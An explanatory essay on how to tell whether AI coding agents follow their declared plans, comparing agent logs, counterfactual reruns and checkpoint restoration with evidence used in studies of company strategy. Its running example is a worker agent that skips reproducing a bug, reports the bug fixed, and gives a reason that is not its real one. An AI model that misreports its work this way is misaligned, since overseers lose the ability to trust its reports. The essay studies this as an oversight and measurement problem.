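# Logs, replay and restartable workers as evidence on whether AI systems follow their plans

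## What it means to say that a system followed its plan

Many AI systems work from a plan, a list of steps that they receive or write before they act. Researchers who study plan-following examine how closely a system's actions match its plan and whether the plan helped produce them. Researchers have long studied the same questions in companies and public bodies, where much of the evidence is what managers say afterwards. A system that runs on language models can provide other evidence, because it can store its messages and actions as it works, and an operator can often rerun it from an earlier point with one thing changed.

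In a system that repairs software, a component called the orchestrator might divide a task and assign each part to a worker. It sends one worker a plan with four steps: find the code responsible for a bug, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and check the patch. The worker opens a few files, edits a function, runs a new test that passes, and reports that it has fixed the bug, but it never reproduced the bug. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same four steps as the default for programming agents, several of which have them in their standing instructions.

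The worker left out the step of running the test before the edit. That step matters because a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code is evidence that the edit removed the fault. If the worker runs the test only after the edit, the test may pass only because it would have passed before as well.

### Agents, tools and workers

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file on its own. It becomes an agent when a developer places it inside a second program, the harness, which acts on its output. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as opening a file or running a test. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models that use tools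 in a loop, with feedback from the environment at each turn. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or the harness reaches a limit.

The model can only use information about the task that is in its context window, the text it can process at once. The worker's window contains the plan, the files it has opened, the error messages and its own earlier writing. The window is limited in size, and apart from notes in files that the worker can reopen, it is the worker's only memory of the job. The model's habits come from training rather than from the window, and it brings them to every task.

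An orchestrator can be an ordinary program or a language model. Anthropic describes the second design as a central model that breaks the task down as it goes, delegates the parts and combines the results. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of such delegation, finds that the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor use this design, and calls the orchestrator the "main agent" and the worker a "sub-agent". Each worker in these tools has its own context window, a specialized prompt (the text a model receives as its instructions) and a restricted set of tools. The worker in the example therefore starts with the orchestrator's message and does not see the earlier exchange between the orchestrator and the user.

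### Why a plan in a prompt is only advice

The plan reaches the worker as a few lines of text in its context window. Unless a developer has added a check, the harness does not compare the next tool call with those lines. Liu and colleagues call a plan of this sort "only advisory and without enforcement". The model produces each action from everything in its context at that moment, and by the thirtieth action, thousands of lines of code and error messages may follow the plan. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan's influence may fade as this material accumulates. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman compares a plan for human action less to a model of the action than to a map, which a traveler uses together with the terrain, and the comparison fits here too.

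Standing instructions have the same status. *How Claude remembers your project*, part of Anthropic's manual for Claude Code, describes them as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action whatever the model produces, a developer has to use a hook, a piece of code that the harness runs before a tool call. A hook could refuse every edit to the application until a failing test exists, which would make that part of the plan enforced rather than merely advisory.

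*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) includes this contrast in its study design. In one condition, the model declares a plan and then acts in an ordinary loop, so the plan is "declared but unenforced". In another, a router passes the task to code that fixes the order of work, so nobody needs to look for evidence that the order held. The code still doesn't determine what happens inside each step. For example, a worker behind the hook could satisfy it with a test that fails because the test itself contains a typing error.

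### Match, dependence and reason

Saying that the worker followed its plan can mean any of three things. *Match* means that its actions fit the plan. *Dependence* means that a different plan would have changed its actions. *Reason* means that it acted for the reasons it stated. People easily mistake one for another because the three tend to go together in a conscientious human employee.

Philosophers discuss the difference between behavior that matches a rule and behavior that depends on it under the heading of rule-following. According to the summary in PhilPapers' *rule following*, Wittgenstein's examples of rules include requests and orders, so a plan in a prompt is similar to cases philosophers already discuss. Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, distinguishes conforming to a rule from following it. A sugar cube always conforms to the rule that it should dissolve when dropped into water,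 but it doesn't follow any rule.

Suppose that on another bug the same worker carries out all four steps in order. The model may have learned from its training a habit of reproducing bugs before patching them, whether or not anyone asks. If so, it would have taken the same actions without the plan. Yamada would still say that the worker follows a rule, since his account covers people who act out of habit, but the rule would come from training rather than from the orchestrator's message.

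Actions can also depend on a plan without matching it. Yamada describes a person who follows a rule to take a pill every six hours but takes one every five because her watch runs fast. Similarly, a worker might write a reproduction test because the plan includes one, then mistakenly run it against an old installed copy of the program without the bug. A strict reader of the record would mark the reproduction step as missing. A poor match is therefore weak evidence that a plan had no influence.

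The worker that skipped the step may have done so because the last line of the plan told it to check the patch. Without that line, the model would have written a test first, but with a check still to come, it went straight to the edit. If so, its actions depend on the plan even though they depart from it. The worker's report, however, gives a different explanation, that the cause of the bug was obvious from the code. That may be true of the code, but it is not why the worker skipped the test, so the case satisfies dependence but not reason.

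The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the problem with someone who sees two reasons to vacuum early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbor, but acts on only one of them. The philosopher Donald Davidson used this possibility to argue that the reasons for which people act are causes of what they do. The entry also distinguishes the consideration in light of which someone acts from the facts that explain the action. If the worker skipped the test because the plan lay too far back in a crowded context window, that fact explains the omission, but the worker didn't skip the test in light of any consideration, and any reason it gives was supplied afterward. Saying that a system acted for the reasons in its written account means only that those considerations produced the action. It doesn't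 require a language model to have beliefs or motives of the human kind.

Whether a worker's action depends on its plan can only be judged against a specific alternative plan. A language model's output varies from run to run, so the claim concerns probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the worker reproduces the bug under the orchestrator's plan, and *q* the probability that it does so under the alternative, with everything else the same. The action depends on the orchestrator's plan, relative to that alternative, if *p* and *q* differ. If the alternative merely omits the reproduction step, the worker may still reproduce the bug out of habit, leaving *q* close to *p*. If the alternative forbids new tests, *q* may fall almost to zero. Omitting a step can thus have little effect on a worker even when forbidding it has a large one, and the statement that the worker "depends on its plan"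 does not distinguish the two cases.

All three claims leave open whether the plan was any good. Oota and colleagues point out that an agent can execute a plan faithfully and fail because the plan did not suit the task. Departing from a plan is not always a fault, either. A worker that skips the reproduction test may have acted sensibly if the bug is a misspelled word in an error message. Researchers who study organizations have long allowed for such departures, and they distinguish deliberate from emergent strategy.

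### Which evidence bears on which claim

A log helps show whether a system's actions matched its plan. The log is everything the system stores about a run, including prompts, messages, tool calls, tool results and settings. The most useful part for this purpose is the transcript, which shows one agent's inputs, written reasoning and actions in order. The worker's transcript, for example, shows no reproduction test before the first edit. Readers must still judge what counts as a reproduction test and whether extra actions count against a match, and researchers who compute compliance scores have to settle these points in advance.

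The outcome of the task cannot replace the log as evidence of whether the worker followed its plan. The patch may be correct even if the worker skipped a step. As Oota and colleagues note, an agent can also reach its goal by a roundabout path, from memory or by chance. Memory is a real possibility in programming, where a model's training data may have included the repaired version of the same code. The worker could then write the correct patch without diagnosing anything.

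A log of one run shows what happened under one plan, but not whether the actions depended on that plan. To test this, an operator can make a counterfactual rerun by returning the worker to the point before its first action, deleting the reproduction step from the plan, changing nothing else, and letting the model act afresh. Repeating this many times with both the original and altered plans gives estimates of *p* and *q*. If the two differ clearly, the plan made a difference. The comparison does not show how, and the worker's own explanation may still be wrong.

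The obvious place to check the claim about reasons is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes two steps, one from reasoning to conclusion and one from conclusion to action. Suppose the worker writes that the cause is plain, that a test would add nothing, and that it will edit the file now. A reader can check from the transcript that it did edit the file, and can judge whether the decision follows from the reasoning before it. Both checks test only for consistency, so a worker could pass them even if the reasoning it wrote had no effect on what it did.

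The claim that a system followed its plan requires *faithful* reasoning, as *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines the term. That paper calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and notes that an explanation can be either without being the other. *State over Tokens* (2025) defines faithfulness causally, as an accurate reflection of the process that drives the model's output. On this definition, reading the text, however carefully, cannot establish whether the reasoning is faithful, because the reader is judging plausibility.

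Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes and produces text. These may show that the model represented information its chain of thought never mentions, for instance that the test suite was slow. But a model can represent information without that information affecting what it does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) makes this distinction, and tests which parts of the process affect the chosen action by altering the reasoning text and the activations and checking whether the action changes. For the worker, this could mean replacing "the cause is plain" with "the cause is unclear" in its chain of thought. If the model then writes a test first, the sentence affected its action, though considerations the worker never wrote down may also have affected it.

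### Systems made of several agents

Delegation adds points where behavior can depart from the plan. The user may have asked for all four steps, but the orchestrator may have left the reproduction step out of the worker's prompt. The worker's behavior would then match the plan it received, while the system as a whole departed from the plan the user saw. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for personal agents, says that the interface between orchestrator and worker "is fundamentally a prompt" and warns that correct delegation therefore depends on how well the orchestrator words the task, with no formal contract. Anyone who says that the system followed its plan has to specify which agent and which plan.

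Information is also lost when a worker reports back. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*, only the worker's final message returns to the main session. The orchestrator in the example reads that the worker has fixed the bug, but nothing in its context window shows that the test came too late. It may base its next assignment on that report. A person who reads only the orchestrator's transcript will find a sound plan and a report of success.

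People read plans largely to learn what a system will do. Anthropic advises developers to show an agent's planning steps for transparency, and a user who approves a plan before the work starts is treating it as a forecast. If declared plans do not predict behavior, they are of little use for this purpose, however sensible the steps look.

A good match between plans and actions over many past runs may be enough to forecast what a worker will do, even if its actions come from habit rather than the plan, so long as the new bugs resemble the old ones. But a user who wants to control the worker, for example by adding a line to the plan telling it to leave the payment code alone, needs its actions to depend on the plan. The worker's reasons also matter when the work changes. A worker that skips writing a test to reproduce a bug because the cause is plain will presumably write one when a bug is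 obscure, but one that skips it because the tests run slowly may skip it then too. A worker's written explanation helps the user tell these cases apart only if it is faithful.

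## How plan-following is studied in human organizations

A company's plan raises the same questions as the steps an orchestrator sends to a worker. For example, a grocery chain's five-year plan might call for opening suburban stores and building a central bakery. Five years later, the chain has opened nine suburban stores but has not built the bakery. It has also bought eleven small-town shops, one at a time, as their owners retired, although the plan did not mention small towns. To judge whether the chain followed its plan, a researcher has to find out what it did and what its managers had intended, and then whether the plan made any difference.

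### Deliberate and emergent strategy

The usual vocabulary for such cases comes from the management scholar Henry Mintzberg. His *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978) defines a strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions", whereas people commonly think of it as a plan that leaders make before they take particular decisions. On Mintzberg's definition, a researcher can identify a strategy from what the organization did and then ask separately whether anyone intended it. The suburban stores look like a deliberate strategy, which the managers intended and carried out. The bakery is an unrealized strategy. The small-town shops form an emergent strategy, a consistent pattern that nobody intended.

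Mintzberg and Waters (1985) placed eight types of strategy along a continuum from deliberate to emergent: planned, entrepreneurial, ideological, umbrella, process, unconnected, consensus and imposed. In a planned strategy, leaders spell out their intentions and use budgets and controls to hold people to them. In an umbrella strategy, leaders set only the limits, and other people choose freely within them. A consensus strategy forms without central direction, as people adjust to one another until they are all doing much the same thing.

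These types make it harder to tell whether an organization followed its plan. If the grocery chain's leaders had told regional managers to buy anything profitable within a day's drive of the warehouse, the small-town shops would fall under an umbrella strategy, and calling them a departure from the plan would be misleading. The suburban stores match the plan but may not depend on it, in the sense used in the previous section. If every grocery chain in the country moved to the suburbs in those years, this one might have done so without a plan.

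### Tracing what an organization did

To find an organization's realized strategies, Mintzberg and his colleagues first listed its decisions and actions in chronological order, using archives, reports and press coverage. For a grocery chain, the list would include the date of every store opening, closure and purchase. They then looked for periods of consistent decisions and for the points at which the pattern changed, which they studied more closely through interviews and documents. Mintzberg's *Tracking Strategies* collects these studies, which usually cover three or four decades, though one covers a century and a half. Their subjects include Volkswagen, Air Canada and the National Film Board of Canada.

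The method has two strengths as a check on plans. A store opening leaves a lease, a building permit and a line in the accounts, so the researcher can confirm it without asking anyone. The list also includes decisions that nobody considered strategic at the time, such as the first purchase of a small-town shop. But the researcher picks out the patterns afterward, and a long enough list of decisions will contain some pattern by chance. As a safeguard, other researchers can check the same dated list and dispute the interpretation.

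Relatively few organization researchers work this way. In *Research Strategies for Organizational History*, Rowlinson, Hassard and Decker argue that organization theorists underuse the archives that organizations keep. They write that historians prefer documents that other people can verify, while organization theorists prefer data that they construct themselves through a repeatable procedure, such as a survey. They cite one textbook that excludes archival research from the proper methods of empirical research because the researcher collects the data instead of generating it.

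Even a complete list of decisions does not show what people intended. Suppose the chain's board minutes record that the directors approved the purchase of a shop in a small town, then another, then nine more. The directors may have wanted a rural business from the start, or they may have judged each shop on its merits. The written plan does not settle the matter either, because managers sometimes write a plan to satisfy a bank, and their real intentions may not appear in any document. Researchers therefore usually end up asking the people who were there, often years later and after everyone has learned how things turned out.

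### What chief executives remember

Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, tested how accurately chief executives recall their firms' past strategies. The executives first described their firms' current strategies. Two years later, he asked them what those strategies had been at the time of the first report. Fifty-eight percent of the later accounts disagreed with the earlier ones, which Golden had validated. The errors appeared to be systematic, and he suggested that they came from faulty memory or from attempts to make past behavior look better.

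The 58 percent figure concerns what the strategy was, not why the executives had pursued it. Whether a plan had guided them seems a harder question to answer correctly, since the answer depends on causes as well as events. If it is harder, there is little reason to expect better accuracy.

In *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997) reexamined the study and concluded that the situation was "not so dire". They considered retrospective reporting viable if the measure used to produce the reports is adequately reliable and valid. A measure is reliable if it gives the same answer when nothing relevant has changed, and valid if it captures what the researcher means to measure. They advised researchers neither to reject retrospective reports nor to use them indiscriminately.

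Suppose, as an invented example, that a questionnaire asks executives which of four short descriptions best fits their firm, and that executives who answer it twice in the same week choose the same description only 70 percent of the time. Thirty percent of the pairs would then disagree before anyone had time to forget anything. A researcher who found 58 percent disagreement after two years would be wrong to attribute all of it to memory or vanity. Validating the earlier reports confirms the baseline but does not make the later answers more reliable. But random variation should produce errors in no particular direction, and Golden found that the errors looked systematic, which counts against random variation as the whole explanation.

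Golden (1997), in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research*, replied that his critics had not fully represented important aspects of his research and had compared it inappropriately with other studies. He also doubted that his findings had driven researchers away from retrospective data, though he thought researchers had perhaps become more careful with it. Both sides therefore accept some use of retrospective reports, and the 58 percent figure is best read as a result for one kind of question, not a general error rate for managers' memories.

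Miller and colleagues' condition is harder to meet for questions about plan-following. A researcher can test the reliability of an answer by asking twice, but to test its validity she needs independent evidence of the right answer. A firm's actions can provide such evidence about its strategy. If she wants to know why a manager signed a lease five years ago, the manager's own account may be the only evidence.

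Researchers can still reduce the error. Huber and Power complained in 1985 that studies of strategy often relied on managers' retrospective reports, though few people had examined the practice critically. They reviewed several sources of inaccuracy and suggested ways to limit them. It helps to interview several participants separately, soon after the event, and to ask about particular acts, such as who proposed the first small-town purchase and when, before asking for any general explanation. Separate interviews expose one person's lapse of memory, because the others are unlikely to share it, but they are much less effective against an error that all the participants have the same reason to make.

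### How a known outcome changes the account

One such shared reason is knowledge of how things turned out. Barry Staw, an organizational psychologist, demonstrated its effect in an experiment published in 1975. Groups of students worked for about 30 minutes on an exercise called the Financial Puzzle. According to The Holmes Report's *everything you think you know about business success you don't*, they estimated a company's future sales and earnings per share from financial data. Staw then told some groups, chosen at random, that they had done well and the others that they had done badly.

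Members were told that their group had performed well or badly, and then described how it had worked together. Rosenzweig (2007) recounts that people who believed their group had performed well described it as more cohesive, with better communication and more openness to change, while those who believed it had performed badly remembered the opposite. McElroy (1979), in *The Attribution Process and Organization Research*, notes that the two sets of groups had not performed significantly differently. Since chance alone decided who received the good news, the news itself is the natural explanation for the different descriptions.

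Staw aimed the experiment at a common type of study, in which researchers survey members of many groups and find that the successful ones report better teamwork. This correlation may arise because good teamwork produces success, or because people who know they succeeded infer that their teamwork was good. Rosenzweig extends the argument to business in general, and holds that many supposed causes of company performance are better understood as results of it.

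Staw's students may have relied on the feedback because they had known each other for only half an hour and had almost nothing else to judge their group by. McElroy, Chacko and Downey (1979), in *Attribution of the 'causes' of performance*, tested this by giving the same exercise to new groups and to groups of students who had worked together for 12 weeks. The new groups reproduced Staw's result almost exactly. In the established groups, shared history offset the feedback less than the researchers had expected. It affected how members rated their own motivation for the task, but it did not reduce the influence of the feedback on their descriptions of the group.

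McElroy also objected that Staw had measured some qualities with a single question and had not reported how reliable his scales were. Data from the replication partly resolved this objection. Coefficient alpha, which measures how closely answers to questions on the same scale agree and has a maximum of 1, was 0.85 for cohesiveness and 0.86 for communication. The scales for task conflict and ability were less reliable, at 0.66 and 0.68.

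McElroy also asked whom a researcher should question if participants' descriptions are biased in this way. In his experiment, each group had two members who folded paper airplanes, two who only watched, and a leader who was secretly working with the experimenter. The groups again received random feedback. It affected some ratings, including those of members' motivation, differently for folders and watchers, so the answer a researcher gets can depend on the informant's role. He mentions a more drastic remedy, which is to rely on observers from outside the group who have not been influenced by knowing the result.

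The experiments show that people's descriptions of a process they have just been through can shift with what they hear about the result. The students had no plan to follow, though, and a short exercise is very different from running a company. Managers also know how their company fared when a researcher asks whether the plan guided it. A manager whose company prospered may well remember that planning meetings gave it direction, while a manager at a failed company may remember similar meetings as confused.

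Karl Weick, another organizational psychologist, described the wider process as retrospective sensemaking. In his account, people in organizations often act first and work out afterward what they were doing. They pick out the past events that fit their present understanding and connect them into a story. A director of the grocery chain who speaks of "our rural strategy" may be sincere, although the eleven purchases only came to look like a strategy once there were several of them. But her account wrongly implies that the chain intended this strategy before the first purchase.

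### Minutes, e-mail and event logs

Besides managers' memories, researchers can use the minutes, letters, budgets and e-mail that companies keep, most of it written before anyone knew the outcome. For example, they can study the messages of about 150 employees of the energy company Enron because a US regulator published them after investigating the company. *Rethinking history and memory in organization studies* (Decker, Hassard and Rowlinson, 2020) distinguishes archival methods from retrospective ones by when the evidence was produced. Historians treat a document as a source that other people can consult and check against further documents, which later readers cannot do with an anonymized interview.

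The people who write records choose what to include. Speakers at EGOS (2014), a conference on organization studies, gave the example of minutes that cover the main points of a meeting but omit the discussion that put them in context. They recommended supplementing archives with newspaper accounts, interviews and memoirs where possible. They also passed on a warning that researchers who do no archival work find it easy to take what interviewees say at face value. Records and interviews can correct each other, at least when their errors have different causes.

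Event logs are the records that most resemble an AI system's log. When a company handles its purchases through software, the software stores an entry for each step, usually with a case number, the name of the activity and the time. Process mining is the analysis of such entries. One branch, conformance checking, compares the event log with a process model, a formal description of the steps a case should go through and the orders in which they may occur.

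Suppose the model for a purchase has five steps: request, approve, order, receive, pay. In one recorded case, a clerk placed the order before the manager approved it, so the entries run request, order, approve, receive, pay. A widely used technique called alignment looks for the cheapest way to reconcile the recorded sequence with the model. It counts one unit of cost for each recorded step that the model does not allow at that point, and one for each required step that the record lacks. Here the cheapest reconciliation treats the early order as an extra step and adds a missing order after the approval, at a cost of 2. The worst possible reconciliation would match nothing at all, and would cost 10, for five recorded steps and five required ones. A common fitness score divides the first number by the second and subtracts the result from 1:

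fitness = 1 − 2/10 = 0.80

If nobody approved the purchase at all, the record contains four steps and is missing one, so the penalty is 1 out of a possible 9, and the fitness is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. This is higher than the score for the purchase with late approval, although most auditors would consider a missing approval worse. An analyst can fix this by giving a missing approval a larger penalty, but then the score reflects her judgment about which steps matter.

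Conformance checking can cover every purchase in a year, while an auditor working by hand might examine a few dozen. It finds skipped approvals, steps in the wrong order and repeated work, and it can show which departments they occur in. But it can check only what the software stored. If a manager approves a purchase by telephone and enters the approval the next morning, the record shows a violation that did not happen, and if she approves it in the system without reading it, the record still shows a correct approval. The results also depend on the model that the records are compared with. A model that permits almost any order of steps will fit almost any record, and one derived from last year's event log describes what people did then, which may differ from what they were told to do.

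Even a perfect fit between the log and the plan does not show that the clerks were following the plan, since the software may have enforced the sequence or the clerks may work in that order from habit.

Companies and AI systems both leave dated records, and both can act in ways that the records miss. The difference between their records is partly one of degree, since an AI system's log can be much fuller. It can include every message that a worker received, whereas a company's event log leaves out what a clerk and her manager said in the corridor.

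### How far an account should move a reader's belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare these kinds of evidence. It starts from the odds that a claim is true before the evidence arrives, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a researcher starts with a 50 percent probability that the grocery chain's plan guided where it opened its stores. All numbers in this example are invented. She interviews the chief executive, who tells her that the plan guided every decision. If the plan did guide the chain, the probability that he would say so is 90 percent. If the chain ignored the plan, the probability is still 85 percent, because the chain has prospered and he presented the plan to the shareholders himself. The likelihood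 ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so her probability rises from 50 percent to just over 51.

If the chief executive had instead admitted that nobody used the plan, his answer would have been stronger evidence, because he had less reason to give it. The probability of that admission is 10 percent if the plan had guided the chain and 15 percent if it had not. The ratio is about 0.67, which would lower her probability that the plan guided the chain to 40 percent.

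Interviewing more managers would add little to the first account, because the managers attended the same celebrations and have heard one another tell the story. If ten accounts were independent, each with a ratio of 1.06, they would together raise the probability to about 64 percent.

The interview is weaker evidence than a letter from the second year of the plan in which a regional manager turns down a profitable downtown site because the plan limits new stores to the suburbs. Suppose a researcher would have a 30 percent chance of finding such a letter if the plan guided the chain, and a 5 percent chance if it did not, since the manager might have used the plan as an excuse. The ratio is 6, which raises the probability that the plan guided the chain from 50 percent to about 86 percent. The letter is stronger evidence mainly because managers would seldom write it unless the plan was constraining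 them. Its date also helps, since the manager could not yet know which stores would succeed. Some records are weak evidence, however. An event log that shows approvals before orders has a ratio near 1 if the purchasing software would have forced that sequence anyway.

### Changing one memo

Better records can raise the ratio, but they still describe only what happened. Suppose the chain's chief executive sent a memo last March telling regional managers not to bid for downtown sites, and none of them did. To find out whether the memo made the difference, a researcher would want to see what the same managers did in the same market without it. An operator can attempt something close to this with an AI worker by restoring it to an earlier state and editing a message.

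The researcher has to look for substitutes because she cannot return the chain to last March, erase what its people have learned since then, and change one memo. She can compare the chain with a rival that sent no such memo, but the rival has different managers and different stores. The chain could instead send the memo to a randomly chosen half of its regions. With enough regions, this experiment would estimate the memo's average effect, but it would not show what the northern region in particular would have done without the memo. It would also be no use for a decision that the whole company makes only once, such as whether to build the bakery. Sending the northern managers a second version this year would not be a rerun either, because they remember the first one and the market has changed.

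## What a pipeline records, and what it takes to restart a worker

An operator can restore an AI worker to an earlier point in a run, but how closely it matches its earlier state depends on what the pipeline (the orchestrator, the workers and the harness around them) stored during the run. The example is again the worker from the first section, which edited a function before reproducing the bug.

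### What a log contains

The harness calls the model once for each step, so a log is mostly a series of requests and responses. Every request includes the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the tool definitions, which give each tool's name, purpose and arguments. It also includes the message history, which consists of the orchestrator's plan, the worker's earlier messages and tool calls, and the results of those calls. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), which describes a tool for finding the step that caused an agent's failure, defines the exact state from which an agent decides as the combination of these elements. Readers of logs easily overlook the tool definitions. If the test tool's definition includes a warning that the full suite takes twenty minutes, the worker may have skipped the reproduction test for that reason, and someone who reads only the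 worker's messages will miss the warning.

The response is the model's output. A model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software that runs it samples one at random according to those probabilities. Sending the same request again may not reproduce the output, so the log has to store it word for word. If the output is a tool call, the log should also hold the call's arguments, its result, and an identifier that links the two. For the worker, the arguments include the exact text of its edit, and the results include the contents of every file it opened.

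OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes how software records its activity, defines fields for system instructions, the chat history that the model received, tool definitions, and the arguments, identifiers and results of tool calls. The field for tool results covers a result "if any and if execution was successful", so a developer should check where the log keeps error messages from failed calls.

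The log should also identify the model and its settings. A dated model version is more useful than a general name, which may point to different versions over time. The settings include the temperature, which controls how often sampling picks less probable text, and, on many recent models, the reasoning effort. OpenAI lists effort levels from "none" to "max", depending on the model. A worker at low effort may skip steps that it would take at high effort. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which sets out a replay protocol, recommends recording both the settings the experimenter requested and those the software sent to the provider. The log should include timestamps as well. When two workers running at once edit the same file, the times help show which one started from the other's version.

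### What logs leave out

Even a log in the standard format may lack some of these entries. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* marks tool definitions as "Opt-In", so logs include them only if a developer enables them. An older version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, also makes capturing prompts and completions optional. It requires software that captures them to let operators turn capture off, partly because users may type in personal information.

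Providers often withhold the reasoning text. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic now tells developers that the text they see is "never the raw chain of thought", and a setting controls whether they receive the summary. Claude Mythos Preview omits it by default, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes a similar policy for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose parameters anyone can download, can return the raw text, but *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* notes that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for the time being.

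Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the developer passes back unchanged as the conversation continues. An operator may therefore be able to give a restored worker its earlier reasoning without reading it. If the log didn't keep the encrypted copy, the restored worker would lack reasoning that the original had.

Text also disappears when a job outgrows the context window. The harness may replace older messages with a summary, a step known as compaction. If the log keeps only the latest version of the history, the plan's original wording may be gone, and a reader then can't tell whether the worker departed from the plan or followed a poor summary of it. Storing every request exactly as the harness sent it avoids this problem but makes the log repetitive, since each request contains most of the one before.

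Workers can communicate in ways that the harness does not record as messages. One worker may leave a note in a shared file that another opens later, or start a program that sends data over the network. The log will contain the command that started the program, but not necessarily what the program sent.

Finally, a log can omit the state of random-number generators. A generator computes a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value, the seed, and a program takes the next number in the sequence whenever it needs to simulate chance. The next number depends on both the seed and how many numbers the program has already taken, so a log that records only the seed is not enough to determine it.

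### The state that a restart has to recover

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, divide the state of a run at step *t* into three parts. The environment state, *s*ₜ, is the world that the worker acts on, such as the files in the repository. The process state, *p*ₜ, is what the running programs hold, including open files and the positions of random sequences. The history, *h*ₜ, is the text that the agent sees. They call the first two together the executable state:

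*x*ₜ = (*s*ₜ, *p*ₜ)

They keep the history separate so that an experimenter can alter what the agent reads while holding everything else fixed.

Restoring only some of these parts can mislead the worker. If the harness restores only the history, the worker returns to a conversation in which it has not yet edited the function, while the file on disk already contains the edit. It might open the file, find no bug and report that there was nothing to do. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that checkpoints in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, hold only this kind of logical state and cannot undo a command's effects on the computer. Two programming agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, reset the files with the version-control program Git but do not restore running processes. A test server that has loaded the edited function into memory could therefore keep using it after the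 file has reverted.

### Re-executing the steps or loading a checkpoint

Programmers faced the same difficulty long before there were agents, with bugs that appear once and don't recur. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes RR, a system that began at Mozilla. It relies on processors being mostly deterministic, meaning that the same instructions on the same data give the same result. RR draws a boundary around a program, records every input that crosses it and every source of chance within it, and later runs the program again with the recorded values. If the recording is complete, the program's memory and computation during replay match those of the original run.

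RR draws its recording boundary between the program and the operating system's kernel. During replay, it supplies the recorded effects of file operations instead of carrying them out again. This kind of replay is useful for re-examining a run. *OmniLink* (2026), which presents a tool for checking the logs of concurrent software against a specification, describes recording each run with RR in addition to logging it. Developers can then pause the replay at a logged operation and examine values that the log never contained.

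The model adds a source of chance to an agent pipeline. Shah adapts the method by recording the model's output like any other unpredictable input. This works as long as the worker repeats what it did before. In a counterfactual rerun, the worker may open a file it did not open the first time, and the recording will have no result to return. *Replayable Financial Agents* warns that a list of recorded responses is not enough here and that the experiment needs a rule for unmatched calls. To let a worker act freely, the operator usually has to provide a working environment in the right state, which can be done in two ways.

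One way to restore the environment is to start from a clean copy and carry out the recorded tool calls in order, without calling the model. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failed agent runs, restores a simulated back office of an online shop this way. Before anything is changed, it checks that every result matches the recorded one byte for byte. Without such a check, the same instructions could lead to a different state without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp raise this objection to a study by Min and colleagues, who returned agents to 590 points where compaction had occurred. Min and colleagues checked that both sides of each comparison had the same recorded code to execute, but did not measure whether they had reached the same state.

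The other way is to load a checkpoint, a saved copy of the state. Copying everything at each step is slow, and Dong and colleagues found it largely unnecessary. In the programming runs they studied, a step changed on average about 12 percent of process memory and 0.005 percent of the file system. Their system, DeltaBox, saves only the changes. It saves files by freezing the current layer of edits and adding an empty layer on top, and it restores them by switching to an older stack of layers. It saves memory by duplicating the running process and keeping one copy frozen. The two copies share each page of memory until one of them changes it. DeltaBox saves both files and memory while the worker waits for the model's next response, so that they reflect the same moment.

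DeltaBox restored a checkpoint in 1.86 milliseconds on average. A baseline that copied the files and re-executed the recorded actions took 14.2 seconds, about half of it on re-execution and most of the rest on restarting the agent and reloading its indexes. Restoring checkpoints for a hundred reruns would take about a fifth of a second with DeltaBox and about 24 minutes with the baseline. Either is fast enough for testing whether a worker depends on its plan. The speedup matters more for training and for searches that backtrack constantly, which are the uses Dong and colleagues had in mind.

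### Identical snapshots that behaved differently

A checkpoint can load quickly and still miss part of the state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with snapshots of AgentCE-Bench, an agent-testing environment in which tools can fail at random at a rate the experimenter sets. A fixed program, rather than a language model, worked through each task and retried failed calls, making up to ten attempts for each item it had to fill in. The snapshots came from 24 states, covering six subject domains, short and long tasks, and points one third and two thirds of the way through a task.

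Hashes were compared to check that restored snapshots were identical. A hash is a short code that a program computes from data, and it almost always differs if the data differ. In a test, the comparison detected all 45 single-field alterations. But a hash cannot reveal anything the snapshot left out.

In the main comparison, each state had its own seed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored each snapshot into a new process with the same seed, let the program run, and compared it with the live run, which had continued from that point. They also restored five copies of each snapshot and compared them with one another.

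| Comparison | States that differed, 5% tool failures | States that differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Re-executed steps against the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored snapshot against the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Five restored copies against one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot with the random position saved, against the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

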